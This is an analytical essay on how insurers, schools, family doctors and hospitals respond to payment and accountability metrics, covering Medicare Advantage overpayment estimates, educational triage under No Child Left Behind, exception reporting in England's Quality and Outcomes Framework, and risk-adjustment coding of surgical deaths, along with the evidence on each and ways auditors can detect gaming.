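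Only 26% of members in 2023 had the records needed for this calculation. Another 39% had switched from traditional Medicare but had too little history there, and 35% had joined Medicare Advantage as soon as they became eligible for Medicare. MedPAC assumes that members in both of these groups have the same ratio as measured members who joined in the same year and resemble them in survival and Medicaid status.

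Overall, for every $100 of expected care that Medicare paid insurers for in 2023, traditional Medicare would have spent $91, so Medicare overpaid by about 10%. The overpayment is projected to be 11% in 2026.

Insurers reject this part of the estimate. *New Analysis Exposes Additional Flaws in MedPAC Report* (2025), which the insurers' trade association AHIP wrote with the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association about an earlier MedPAC report, called favourable selection an "unsubstantiated assumption". That is wrong about the members MedPAC can measure, because the calculation starts from what they actually spent. The criticism is fairer for MedPAC's treatment of the other three-quarters. If those members showed no selection at all, the $57 billion would fall to roughly $15 billion.

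The available evidence suggests that new Medicare Advantage members had lower health spending before they joined than people who chose traditional Medicare. MedPAC cites a study of about 11,000 people who joined Medicare Advantage at 65. Before joining, they had spent about 13% less, after risk adjustment, than people who chose traditional Medicare. MedPAC calculates from another study that the difference was 23% among people who had Medicaid before Medicare. Neither group represents all new members, but both gaps are larger than the one MedPAC assumes.

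Another objection is that the two programmes offer different things. Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, complained in *MedPAC Analysis Highlights Progress, Still Needs to Account for Differences* (2026) that MedPAC fails to capture this. Medicare Advantage members do get extra benefits and a yearly limit on what they pay, which traditional Medicare lacks, so some of the $76 billion buys them something. That affects whether the extra spending is worthwhile, but not how large it is. MedPAC says it can't judge the value of the extras because insurers' data don't show how much members use them.

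The Better Medicare Alliance (2026) also complained in June that MedPAC relies on outdated data. The complaint has some merit on selection, because the latest data are from 2023, the year before Medicare began phasing in a new risk-score formula. Chernew and Masi defend MedPAC's method in the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry*, but agree that researchers should keep refining the methods and comparing estimates.

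### Insurers' design and members' own choices

The $57 billion includes money that insurers would gain even without manipulating who joins. Suppose two women have the same diagnoses. One dislikes going to the doctor, so she accepts a limited network and joins a Medicare Advantage plan with a low premium. The other won't give up her cardiologist and stays in traditional Medicare. The insurer profits from these choices even if it never considered selection when it designed the plan. MedPAC says the available data often make it impossible to separate the causes of selection.

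Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes Geruso and Layton on a similar distinction in economic theory. Some models take insurance policies as given, so selection affects only their prices, while in others selection also changes what the policies cover. The exchange study supports the second kind, because it found that drug lists varied with the errors in the payment formula.

Even then, an insurer may have little choice. If it covered multiple sclerosis drugs generously while its rivals didn't, it would attract their unprofitable patients and lose $14,000 a year on each.

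Medicare overpays whether insurers attract healthy members or healthy members choose the plan on their own, so it could correct the payment without knowing which happened. Rules about drug lists and hospital networks would reduce only the selection that insurers cause.

### Recording more diagnoses

An insurer can also collect more money for its existing members by recording more diagnoses. In an example from MedPAC, Medicare would have paid $6,726 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man's age and other basic characteristics, plus $1,284 for his diabetes, a total of $8,010. If his insurer had also recorded vascular disease, the payment would have risen by $3,620 to $11,630, whether or not the diagnosis changed his treatment. Medicare introduced this kind of formula in 2004, and a later section describes how insurers responded.

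Insurers find extra diagnoses by searching medical charts and arranging health assessments. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every diagnosis, because Medicare mostly pays them for procedures. Many of the extra diagnoses may therefore be genuine, though some are fraudulent. Even the genuine ones lead to overpayment, because Medicare calculated the price of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's less complete records.

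To measure the effect, MedPAC compares the risk scores of people in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare who have the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status. It projects that Medicare Advantage scores will be about 10% higher in 2026. Medicare cuts all Medicare Advantage scores by 5.9%, but they remain about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion.

| Difference from traditional Medicare, 2026 | Share | Amount |
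|---|---|---|
| Before selection and coding | −1% | −$3 billion |
| Favourable selection | 11% | $57 billion |
| Extra diagnosis coding, after the 5.9% cut | 4% | $22 billion |
| Total | 14% | $76 billion |

The coding estimate assumes that similar people are equally ill in both programmes. In one study that MedPAC cites, laboratory tests and medical records showed that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was more common. In another study, obesity appeared 96% more often in insurers' payment data than in traditional Medicare's, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Together, these studies are good evidence that much of the gap comes from differences in how illnesses are recorded.

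The size of the gap is less certain. After new data arrived, MedPAC lowered its estimate for 2025 from 16% to 12%, before the 5.9% cut. Buck's memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, *MedPAC* (2026), cites an analysis in which leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, put the gap at only 1.5% to 2%. If that is right, the $22 billion is too high, but the $57 billion for selection doesn't change, because MedPAC estimates the two separately. In its *HLC Statement* (2026), the Healthcare Leadership Council, another industry group, accepted that MedPAC had made its coding estimate more accurate but still rejected the adjustment for selection.

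AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) makes a weaker objection, that CMS rejected MedPAC's figures by keeping the cut at 5.9%, the legal minimum. CMS has made only the minimum cut every year since 2014, while MedPAC's estimate of the gap has ranged from about 8% to 17%, so the size of the cut is little evidence of the size of the gap.

The same percentage cut applies to every insurer, however many diagnoses it records. An insurer whose scores match traditional Medicare's loses 5.9%, while one whose scores are 20% higher still receives about 13% too much. In 2024, eight Medicare Advantage organisations were above that 20% level, while 16% of members were in plans that recorded too few diagnoses to offset the cut. Insurers that record more diagnoses can spend the extra money on benefits to attract members from those that record fewer.

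## Schools: attention to pupils near the pass mark and control over who is tested

Most American public schools must accept the children who live nearby, just as Medicare Advantage insurers must accept every eligible applicant. But schools still decide which pupils get extra help, and they have some control over which pupils take the test.

### What No Child Left Behind rewarded

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required schools to test every pupil in reading and maths each year from third to eighth grade. Each state chose a score that counted as "proficient" and set a minimum share of pupils who had to reach it. That share was supposed to reach 100% by 2014, and a school that kept missing its targets could eventually lose its staff, pass to private management or close (Ravitch, Forte and colleagues, 2022, in *Policy Dialogue*).

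A school also had to meet the target separately for groups such as poor pupils and pupils with disabilities. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) reports that a group that missed the target could still pass if the share of its pupils below the pass mark fell by a tenth in a year, for example from 40% to 36%.

The separate targets had a good purpose, because a single average for the whole school can hide poor pupils' weak results when better-off pupils do well. Forte, who led the Education Trust, an American advocacy group, argues that the law ended a time when nobody knew whether all pupils were getting the support they needed.

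A school judged by how many pupils pass gets no credit when a pupil improves but still fails, or when a pupil who was already above the pass mark improves further. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and a school has time to tutor only one of three pupils.

| Pupil | Score without tutoring | Score with tutoring | Gain | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 150 | 170 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 195 | 205 | 10 | 1 |
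| Chloe | 240 | 245 | 5 | 0 |

Ana would learn twice as much as Ben from the same tutoring, but only tutoring Ben would raise the pass rate. If the school tutors Ben for that reason, it is skimping on Ana.

The incentive is weaker if the school looks further ahead. If tutoring moved Ana up by 20 points every year, she would pass in the third year. A school that expects to keep her, and whose target is rising towards 100%, has a reason to start tutoring her now. That reason is much weaker if the school faces sanctions after this spring's test.

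### Evidence that schools favoured pupils near the line

Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* quotes a 2006 article in which the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described a consultant telling teachers to sort their pupils by colour. Pupils who were sure to pass were green, those who could pass with a little help were yellow, and those who had no chance or whose scores didn't count were red. The consultant told the teachers to concentrate on the yellow pupils, or "bubble kids", because "They'll give you the biggest return on your investment."

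In *Below the bubble*, Booher-Jennings studied an urban elementary school in Texas and found that teachers diverted resources to pupils they believed were close to passing. She called this "educational triage", after the way medics sort casualties. Her study is good evidence that triage happens and that teachers do it knowingly, but a study of one school can't show how common it is or how much the other pupils lose.

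*Left Behind by Design* (2010), by Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, examines how pupils' scores in Chicago changed when test results began to carry consequences. The city's school district introduced consequences in 1996, and No Child Left Behind added new ones in 2002. For each reform, Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took a test once it counted with pupils with similar earlier scores who had taken the same test before it counted. Reading and maths scores rose among pupils whose earlier scores were in the middle of the distribution, but not among those with the lowest earlier scores. The evidence for the highest scorers was mixed.

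Better teaching for everyone would probably have helped the lowest scorers too. Their lack of a gain doesn't prove that teachers ignored them, because they may be harder to help within a year. But the pass mark varied between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach's results suggest that teachers' attention shifted with it, which the difficulty of helping low scorers wouldn't explain.

### Why other studies found no triage

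In the Education Next article, Matthew Springer analysed the maths scores of 300,000 pupils in one western state from 2002–03 to 2004–05. The state tested pupils in autumn and spring. Within days of the autumn test, teachers received a forecast of each pupil's spring score, so they knew which pupils were near the pass mark. If schools practised triage, those pupils should have gained the most.

In schools that had missed their targets the year before, the lowest scorers gained about 0.20 standard deviations more than expected, roughly twice as much as pupils just below the pass mark. Pupils above the pass mark didn't lose ground in these schools, but they did in schools that had met their targets.

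Springer's results may differ from the Chicago results partly because of how he defined an expected gain. Test scores partly reflect luck, so pupils with very low autumn scores tend to improve by spring even without extra help. To allow for this, he divided pupils in each grade and year into 20 groups by autumn score and compared each pupil's gain with the gains of others in the same group. But if every school in the state neglected its lowest scorers, those pupils would be compared with one another, and the neglect wouldn't appear. The method can therefore show that struggling schools treated their weakest pupils better than other schools did, but not that those pupils did as well as they would have without the law.

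In *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, Ballou and Springer (2017) compared maths scores in the same grade before and after that grade began to count under the US No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB). They could do this because states at first had some freedom to choose which grades counted. In general, they found no evidence that pupils near the pass mark gained at the expense of those far below it. They found inconsistent signs that pupils at the top did worse.

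This is stronger evidence against widespread triage, but the comparison could still understate how much triage occurs. A school whose fifth-grade scores already count has a reason to prepare its fourth-graders too, so its behaviour may change little when fourth-grade scores begin to count.

The places studied also differed. In the state that Springer studied, 83% of pupils were white, schools were small and often rural, and between 53% and 90% of pupils were proficient in maths, depending on the grade and year. Where most pupils pass, many of those who fail may be close enough to the pass mark to be worth helping. In a large city where many pupils are far below it, a school that needs quick results has more reason to ignore some of them. Triage therefore seems to happen in some schools, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the usual result of the law.

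### Reclassifying pupils as disabled

A school can also raise its pass rate by keeping pupils who are likely to fail out of the count. When Florida introduced a new state test in 1996–97, schools' results excluded the scores of pupils in most disability categories. Figlio and Getzler followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large Florida counties to see whether schools began to classify more of them as disabled. They used free school lunches as their measure of low family income.

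| Share of pupils in exempt disability categories | 1991–92 | 1995–96 | 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for free lunches | 8.7% | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Not eligible | 6.1% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| All pupils | 7.3% | 8.8% | 10.8% |

The special education rate for poorer pupils was already rising by about half a percentage point a year before the test began, and then rose by almost 0.9 points a year. The earlier rise may simply reflect schools getting better at recognising learning difficulties. Figlio and Getzler acknowledge that too few pupils may have been receiving special education before.

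Better recognition of disabilities doesn't easily explain which pupils schools reclassified. Fourth grade was the first in which scores had consequences for the school. Among poorer third-graders with no exempt disability, schools classified 3.3% as having one by fourth grade before the test was introduced, and 3.8% afterwards. The figure for better-off pupils stayed at 1.9%, and there was no significant change for either group in any other elementary grade. Schools also became more likely to move low scorers from a disability category whose scores counted to one whose scores didn't.

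The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Figlio and Getzler also used models that follow individual pupils over time. After allowing for separate trends by income, these models imply that testing raised the classification rate of poorer pupils by 4.8 percentage points, almost twice the entire rise in their rate over the three years. The two figures needn't match, because pupils enter and leave the data every year. But in the two counties that also had earlier test scores, the same model gives only 2.8 points.

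Figlio and Getzler describe research by Julie Cullen and Randall Reback, who found that Texas schools influenced which pupils were tested in response to the state's rating thresholds. A school just short of a higher rating gains much more by exempting a few low scorers than a school far from any threshold. A general rise in disability diagnoses wouldn't follow that pattern. But other research by Cullen estimated that funding rules explained nearly 40% of the growth in Texas's disability rates.

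Special education costs 1.9 times as much per pupil as ordinary schooling, so a reclassified pupil may get useful extra help. But the long-term results from Texas are discouraging. According to Education Next (2022), higher-performing schools trying to earn a favourable rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting low scorers, who were later less likely to complete college and earned less. In another group of Texas schools under pressure, pupils took more maths, were more likely to finish a four-year college and earned more at age 25. The same rating system helped some pupils and harmed others, depending on whether their school could gain more easily by teaching them or by leaving them out.

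No Child Left Behind required schools to test pupils with disabilities and count their results, but Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would still have reasons to misclassify pupils. A disability classification could give a pupil extra time on the test, which might help almost anyone. A school whose disabled pupils were missing their target could also add "ringers" to that group, such as strong pupils with mild dyslexia.

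In a draft paper using Texas data from 1994 to 2019, Choi found that when the scores of pupils in special education had to count towards school ratings, schools exempted more of these pupils from the test, especially those with low past scores. The exemptions made pupils less likely to graduate from high school or have jobs as adults. Some pupils need an exemption, but the number who do wouldn't suddenly grow when their scores began to count.

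### Suspensions, repeated grades and missing pupils

A suspended pupil may miss the test. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), David Figlio examined about 42,000 incidents in Florida in which schools suspended two pupils whose earlier scores he knew. The lower-scoring pupil got a longer suspension on average throughout the year, perhaps because low scorers had worse disciplinary records or had done something worse. But the gap widened around the test, and only in the grades that took it. This doesn't prove that schools used suspensions to keep low scorers from the test, since low scorers might behave worse when a test makes them anxious, but the pattern fits that explanation well.

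Figlio and Getzler cite a 2002 version of this research, which found that low scorers received fewer and shorter suspensions in the weeks of cramming before the test. The two findings are compatible, because a school that wants better results has reason to keep these pupils in class while they can still learn something useful for the test, and then to keep them away on test day.

If the state tests tenth grade but not ninth, a school can also make weak pupils repeat ninth grade. In *Accountability Texas-style*, Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008) found that sharp increases in the number of ninth-graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school were associated with higher tenth-grade scores and ratings. But some pupils benefit from repeating a year after failing their courses, and others disappear from the records because their families move, so the association doesn't show how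 many pupils a school held back or pushed out for its own benefit. They also found that pupils with low scores in elementary school were more likely to miss the state test. Schools' gains on the state test didn't appear on a test with lower stakes.

Some pupils leave school altogether. In 1999 a Virginia school superintendent complained that the state's exams made it "actually to the school's advantage to drop slow learners". Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, calls it "off-rolling" when a school removes a pupil from its register without a formal exclusion, mainly for the school's own benefit. English schools have a reason to do this before the exams pupils take at about 16, because the published results cover only pupils still on the register in January of the exam year.

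In 2018 Ofsted reported that about 19,000 pupils, or 4%, had left their school between the last two years before those exams, and that about half of them didn't reappear at another state-funded school. The 19,000 include pupils who moved abroad, went to private schools or had parents who wanted to teach them at home, so the number off-rolled at that stage is at most 19,000 and could be much lower.

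### The 95% participation rule

No Child Left Behind limited absences by requiring schools to test at least 95% of the pupils in each group. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced it in 2015, kept this requirement and added a rule for calculating the proficiency rate: states must divide the number of proficient pupils by the number tested or by 95% of the number they should have tested, whichever is larger. Once more than 5% of pupils are absent, each further absence has the same effect on the rate as a failure.

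Suppose a school has 100 tenth-graders, 70 of whom would pass the test. The school finds a way to keep 15 of the pupils likely to fail from taking it.

| What the school does | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests everyone | 70 / 100 | 70.0% |
| Keeps 15 away, and the state counts only pupils tested | 70 / 85 | 82.4% |
| Keeps 15 away, and the state applies the 2015 rule | 70 / 95 | 73.7% |
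| Made the 15 repeat ninth grade, and tests all 85 others | 70 / 85 | 82.4% |

The rule removes most of the advantage of keeping pupils away on test day, although the school still gains a little from the first five. It doesn't affect pupils who repeated ninth grade, because they aren't in tenth grade when the state counts. A school gets the same benefit by removing pupils from its register.

### Growth measures and school ratings in 2026

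The 2015 law also dropped the federal target of 100% proficiency and allowed states to count pupils' growth in their school ratings. If a school earns credit for each point gained, it does best to tutor Ana, because she would gain 20 points and Ben only 10. But if she needed more hours than Ben for each point, the school would leave her out again. A later section describes a way to pay teachers according to how each pupil ranks among pupils who started at the same level.

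Growth measures also have little effect if a school can earn its rating in another way. In Texas's 2026 ratings, according to the Bush Center, a policy institute, each school gets separate scores for achievement and progress. The higher of the two makes up 70% of its rating, and a score for narrowing gaps between groups makes up the rest. A school with 82 for achievement, 74 for progress and 70 for narrowing gaps gets 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 70 = 78.4, which is a C. Raising its progress score to 80 wouldn't raise its rating unless the work also narrowed the gaps. A school can also score well on progress without much growth, because that score can instead reflect how it compares with schools that have similar shares of poor pupils.

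If a Texas school gets a D or an F five years in a row, the state must either close it or replace the district's elected board. In January 2026 The Texas Tribune described the takeover of Fort Worth's schools as the second-largest in the state's history, barring an appeal. Since one failing school can lead the state to replace the whole board, a district has reason to concentrate on schools that are close to the five-year limit and could reach a C, much as a teacher concentrates on pupils near the pass mark. That could help pupils at those schools but harm pupils at a school that has only just begun to fail.

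Texas plans to replace its single yearly exam with shorter tests at the beginning, middle and end of the year, starting in 2027–28. Only the last will count towards ratings, according to *Accountability without justice* (2025), a blog post critical of the change. The earlier tests could show teachers which pupils need help while there is still time to give it. They could also show which pupils are just below the pass mark, as the autumn forecasts did in the state that Springer studied.

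## Leaving patients out of the count and changing what is counted

British family doctors can remove patients from their results with the payer's permission. In April 2004 the National Health Service (NHS) introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied about a quarter of family doctors' income to measures of their care. *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2007) estimates that an average practice of four doctors could earn about £130,000 a year from the framework. The NHS didn't pilot it and had no national figures on practices' earlier performance, so it is hard to tell how much the payments improved care.

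### How excluding a patient raises pay

Around half of the money depended on clinical indicators, such as the share of a practice's heart-disease patients whose blood pressure was 150/90 or lower. For this indicator, a practice earned nothing if 25% of patients or fewer met the target, and the full amount if 70% or more did. Between these two thresholds, its points rose in a straight line:

points = maximum points × (achievement − 25%) / (70% − 25%)

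A practice's achievement is N / (P − E), where N is the number of patients who meet the target, P is the number on its register for the disease, and E is the number it excludes. The framework's term for excluding a patient was "exception reporting".

Suppose a practice has 200 patients with heart disease, and 130 of them have their blood pressure under control. The indicator carried up to 19 points, and in 2005–06 a point was worth £124.60 to an average practice. (The table leaves out the adjustments for a practice's size and for how common the disease is among its patients.)

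| What the practice does | Patients who meet the target | Patients counted | Achievement | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 130 | 200 | 65.0% | £2,104 |
| Controls ten more patients' blood pressure | 140 | 200 | 70.0% | £2,367 |
| Excludes 15 patients with high blood pressure | 130 | 185 | 70.3% | £2,367 |

Either change earns the practice another £263. Excluding fifteen patients is less work, because it takes only fifteen entries on a computer, while controlling ten more patients' blood pressure takes appointments, new prescriptions and some persuasion. At 65% achievement, each exclusion earns about two-thirds as much as each success. Above 70%, neither earns the practice anything more, so it has no financial reason to exclude anyone.

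Exclusions also removed only failures from a practice's figures, because the NHS computer system put any excluded patient who went on to meet the target back into the count as a success.

### Why the framework allows exclusions

A blood-pressure target that suits most people can harm a frail woman of 90 who faints whenever her doctor raises the dose. Without exclusions, her doctor would lose money by leaving the dose alone. The rules therefore let a practice exclude patients who were terminally ill or extremely frail, who couldn't tolerate a drug or were already taking the highest dose they could, or who had just joined the practice. It could also exclude patients who refused treatment or hadn't come for a review after three invitations within a year.

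Patients may be worse off when doctors can't exclude them from the figures. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012) cites research on a Californian scheme under which some practices forced patients who didn't follow medical advice off their lists. A British doctor could exclude such a patient from the figures and keep treating them.

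Setting the upper threshold below 100% also gives patients some protection, because a practice can earn full pay even if some of them refuse. But the practice then earns nothing extra for treating patients beyond the threshold. *Mind the gap!*, an analysis of every practice in England, found that practices earned a share of the maximum payment that was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than the share of eligible patients who received the care. It attributed 52% of this gap to the thresholds, which applied to every practice, so they accounted for more of it than doctors' decisions about whom to exclude.

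Most practices treated more patients than they needed to for full payment. In Scotland in 2005–06, about 91% of results were above the upper threshold, and practices could have treated 12.4% fewer patients without losing any income. Gravelle and colleagues take this as evidence of altruism. Some of the extra treatment may have been caution, since a practice that aims exactly for the threshold risks falling short, but caution alone can't easily explain such a large margin.

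### How many patients doctors excluded

In England, exclusions were fairly rare. A 2006 study led by Tim Doran found that practices excluded a median of 6% of patients in the framework's first year. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *exception reporting improves pay performance benefits*, his 2008 study found a median of 5.3% for the following year, with exclusions accounting for an estimated 1.5% of the programme's total cost. By 2008–09 the median was 4.5%, although the indicators had changed.

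Exclusion rates varied with the type of indicator. In 2008–09 the median rate was 2.4% for indicators that required a measurement, such as taking a patient's blood pressure, and 10% for those that required a treatment. The highest rate was 24.4%, for prescribing beta blockers to people with heart disease. We would expect roughly this pattern if doctors excluded patients honestly, because almost anyone can have their blood pressure taken, but beta blockers are unsafe for some people with asthma.

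For 37 of the 62 clinical indicators, Doran and colleagues could also see why practices had excluded patients. About 41% of exclusions were for logistical reasons, such as a recent diagnosis or a service that wasn't available. Another 30% were refusals by patients, and the rest were recorded as clinical. More than 100,000 people with asthma declined a review. The median practice recorded refusals from 0.44% of its patients, but one practice in a hundred recorded them from more than 5.7%.

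These figures are least informative about the indicators with the most exclusions. For the other 25 indicators, including all those that required a treatment, the data combined patients who had refused with those for whom the treatment was unsuitable.

Exclusions added about £30.8 million to practices' pay in 2008–09, or 5.4% of what they earned from clinical indicators. The NHS would have lost that much to improper exclusions only if every exclusion that raised a practice's pay had been improper. More than a quarter of the money came from two indicators, one for assessing the severity of depression and one for reviewing the care of people with psychotic illness. Many doctors found the depression indicator unworkable, so a high exclusion rate can be a sign of a bad target as well as of improper exclusions.

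### Evidence of gaming in Scotland

Gravelle and colleagues looked for more exclusions among practices below the upper threshold than among those above it, because excluding a patient can raise a practice's pay only below the threshold. But comparing the two groups in the same year would be misleading, because practices can get above the threshold by excluding patients. In the Scottish data for 2005–06, practices above the threshold had excluded more patients than those below it.

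The researchers therefore grouped practices by their results in 2004–05, the framework's first year, and compared their exclusions in the second year. Practices that had missed the threshold for an indicator excluded 0.87 percentage points more patients than those that had reached it. The average exclusion rate was 7.92%, so if the whole difference was gaming, about one in nine exclusions at the practices that had missed the threshold was improper.

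They also examined the disease registers. A practice below the threshold could gain by leaving a poorly controlled patient off the register. A practice above it could gain by adding patients, because the payment per point rose with the square root of the share of its patients with the disease. A practice that increased its register by 10% and stayed above the threshold would have earned about 5% more. Practices that had been above the thresholds in the first year reported more disease in the second for all eight conditions studied, and the difference was statistically significant for four.

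The register result is the weaker evidence of gaming. A well-organised practice might both treat its patients better and find more people with undiagnosed diabetes, as the NHS would want. Practices that had managed their own budgets in the 1990s excluded more patients than others. Gravelle and colleagues point out that the exclusion rules concern the patient and not the practice, but here too there may be an innocent explanation, which is that these practices were better at paperwork.

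### How both findings can be right

Doran's studies found little sign of widespread gaming, and the Scottish study found that practices responded to the money. Both can be true because most practices had nothing to gain from excluding a patient. In Scotland, about a quarter of results fell short of the upper threshold in the first year. If practices improperly excluded an extra 0.87% of patients in those cases and none in the others, they would have improperly excluded about two extra patients per thousand overall.

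The Scottish pattern also appeared in England. Doran and colleagues found that practices that had missed full payment for an indicator the year before had exclusion rates about 2.3 percentage points higher than practices that had earned it. Missing full payment was the strongest predictor of exclusion they found, with a much larger effect than local poverty.

But extra exclusions after a bad year may be proper. A practice at 80% has no reason to record that a patient refused a blood test, because the record wouldn't change its pay, while a practice at 65% has a reason to record every refusal. Suppose ten patients refuse at each practice, and the first records two of them while the second records all ten. The second practice's exclusion rate is five times as high, although it has followed the rules more carefully. The comparison therefore shows that money affects what doctors record, but not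 how many of the extra exclusions were false.

*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, a study of practices that left the framework for another incentive scheme, found similarly ambiguous evidence. These practices tended to exclude fewer patients, as we would expect if they had been using exclusions to earn money. But their results also fell on several indicators, including some they were still paid for, and the study suggests that inconsistent administration could be part of the reason. It had no data on whether the exclusions were clinically justified.

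### Whom doctors excluded, and what an auditor could see

*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, found that older, poorer and sicker patients were slightly more likely to be excluded from the count, and that excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. Terminal illness is one of the permitted reasons for exclusion, so the higher death rate doesn't show that exclusion harmed patients.

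The reasons for excluding patients matter more than the number excluded. *Are different groups of patients with stroke more likely to be excluded*, a Scottish study, found that the stroke patients whom doctors recorded as "unsuitable" were more often old, female or suffering from dementia. Those who had refused, or hadn't answered letters, were more often young or from poor areas. Doctors may have been right to exclude the first group, but the second may have needed a follow-up call.

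HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, published the 2006–07 exclusion rates of 8,331 practices for heart disease, lung disease and diabetes. The average was 7.4%, and 168 practices had rates at least twice as high. The clearest warning signs were in the simplest indicators, such as taking a heart patient's blood pressure once in 15 months. Few patients are too ill to have their blood pressure taken, and the average practice excluded one in a hundred from that indicator, but 20 practices excluded at least ten times as many.

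An unusual exclusion rate is a reason to check the records, but it isn't proof of cheating. HSJ contacted the 15 practices with the highest rates and found no evidence of gaming. Their most common explanation was that patients had repeatedly failed to attend. Laurence Buckman, who chaired the doctors' union committee for general practice, attributed his own practice's 13.1% rate to its many very elderly patients with dementia or on maximum doses. Local health authorities were supposed to check such explanations, but almost half told the National Audit Office that their checks weren't robust.

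The timing of exclusions can help an auditor choose which records to read. Richardson, in a Harvard doctoral thesis on the framework, found that practices' behaviour changed distinctly at the upper payment thresholds, at the test scores that separate success from failure, and at the end of the financial year. If a practice excludes few patients until March, then excludes just enough to reach 70%, an auditor should read those patients' notes. The auditor should also check blood-pressure readings just below the limit. Repeating a reading of 152 is good medicine if the patient was nervous, but a doctor who repeats only high readings will record too many successes.

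A practice that excludes patients honestly leaves evidence in their notes. When a patient refused care, the rules required the practice to speak to the patient personally and record the patient's reasons. An honest practice would do this at the time of the refusal, even if it had not yet reached the threshold or had already passed it, and would offer the care again later. Tower Hamlets, one of the poorest parts of London, had an exclusion rate below the national average. Its health authority visited the practices with the highest rates and pressed them to text patients or phone them in their own language instead of relying on letters.

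### Personalised care adjustments and the framework in 2025–26

Scotland ended its version of the framework in April 2016, as *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* notes. England kept the framework but replaced exception reporting with the "personalised care adjustment" in 2019. A practice now has to give one of five reasons for leaving a patient out: the care is unsuitable for the patient, the patient declined it, the patient didn't respond to invitations, the service isn't available, or the patient has only recently joined the practice or received the diagnosis.

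The separate reasons should make an audit easier, because auditors can now tell a refusal from an allergy. But a patient excluded for either reason still leaves the denominator, so a practice below the upper threshold still earns more by excluding someone who has missed the target.

For the year starting in April 2025, NHS England dropped about thirty indicators and moved much of the money attached to them into preventing heart disease and stroke, with higher upper thresholds. Fewer indicators mean less paperwork, but higher thresholds give more practices a reason to exclude patients. A practice at 75% gains nothing from an exclusion when the threshold is 70%, but if the threshold rises to 85%, it gains from every exclusion until it reaches 85%. It also gains from treating more patients, which is the reason for raising the threshold. To judge whether the change worked, officials should look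 at the share of all registered patients, including excluded ones, who received the care.

### Deaths after day 30

A hospital can also keep a bad result out of the count by delaying it until the measured period ends. Many published death rates for surgery cover only the 30 days after the operation. Suppose a patient is on a ventilator on day 27 with no prospect of recovery. If the doctors withdraw treatment that day, the death counts against the surgeon. They could avoid this by waiting until day 31, but the patient would then spend four more days in intensive care only to improve the surgeon's death rate.

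The evidence that surgeons delay deaths past day 30 is mixed. Maxwell and colleagues (2014) examined the daily risk of death in American hospitals after heart surgery and found a rise around day 30. Hua and colleagues (2017) tested this more directly by comparing bypass patients in Massachusetts, which publishes 30-day deaths, and New York, which also counts later deaths in hospital. If surgeons were delaying deaths because of the deadline, the daily risk should have jumped just after day 30 in Massachusetts but not in New York. It didn't jump in either state. That is good evidence against a large effect in Massachusetts, though deaths that late are rare after bypass surgery, so the study could have missed a few delayed ones.

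An auditor would look for too few deaths in the last days before the deadline and too many in the first days after it. This check works only on data pooled from many hospitals, because one surgeon may have only one death in that fortnight, and a patient who dies on day 32 may have been improving on day 28. In an honest hospital, the notes would show that doctors and relatives discussed withdrawing treatment when the patient's condition changed, regardless of how many days had passed since the operation.

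Counting every death before discharge, as well as every death within 30 days, removes most of the advantage of delaying a death past day 30. A hospital could still transfer a dying patient elsewhere, so the count also has to follow patients after they leave. A 90-day limit makes it much harder to delay a death past the limit, but more of the deaths it adds will be unrelated to the operation.

### Recording patients as sicker

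Risk adjustment gives a hospital a reason to record more of its patients' illnesses. If four of a surgeon's patients die and the model predicts four deaths, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. If the hospital records more of the same patients' illnesses and the expected number rises to five, the ratio falls to 0.8, although the same four people have died.

New York's bypass reports gave hospitals this incentive from the start. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the recorded share of patients with other serious conditions rose steeply between 1989 and 1991. Recorded chronic lung disease, for example, more than doubled. Patients' health can't have changed that much in two years. Green and Wintfeld estimated that the change in recording accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate. Other causes, including better surgery and the selection of easier patients,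 would account for the rest.

Much of the new recording may have been accurate, since nobody had much reason to note a bypass patient's mild lung disease before the reports. But accurate recording can distort a comparison if some hospitals adopt it sooner than others, or if officials compare this year's thorough records with last year's sparse ones. The same problem arises with the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers add to their members' records.

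English hospitals could similarly improve their death ratios by coding more patients as receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering when a cure is unlikely. A widely published measure compared each hospital's deaths with the number expected, and it gave patients with this code a higher expected risk of dying. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths and 100 expected deaths, a ratio of 1. If it adds the code to 50 patients and the expected risk for each rises from 20% to 60%, expected deaths rise by 20 and the ratio falls to 100/120, or 0.83. After new guidance on the code in 2007, some hospitals began to use it much more often, and their ratios improved.

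An auditor would see the hospital's ratio fall while the number of deaths stayed the same, and the use of one code jump within a few months. That pattern fits both false coding and the overdue correction of poor records. To tell them apart, the auditor has to compare the codes with something the coders don't control, such as the palliative-care team's own list of the patients it saw. For lung disease in New York, this would be breathing-test results. An honest hospital uses the same written definition for patients who die and patients who survive, and doesn't go back through the notes only after a death.

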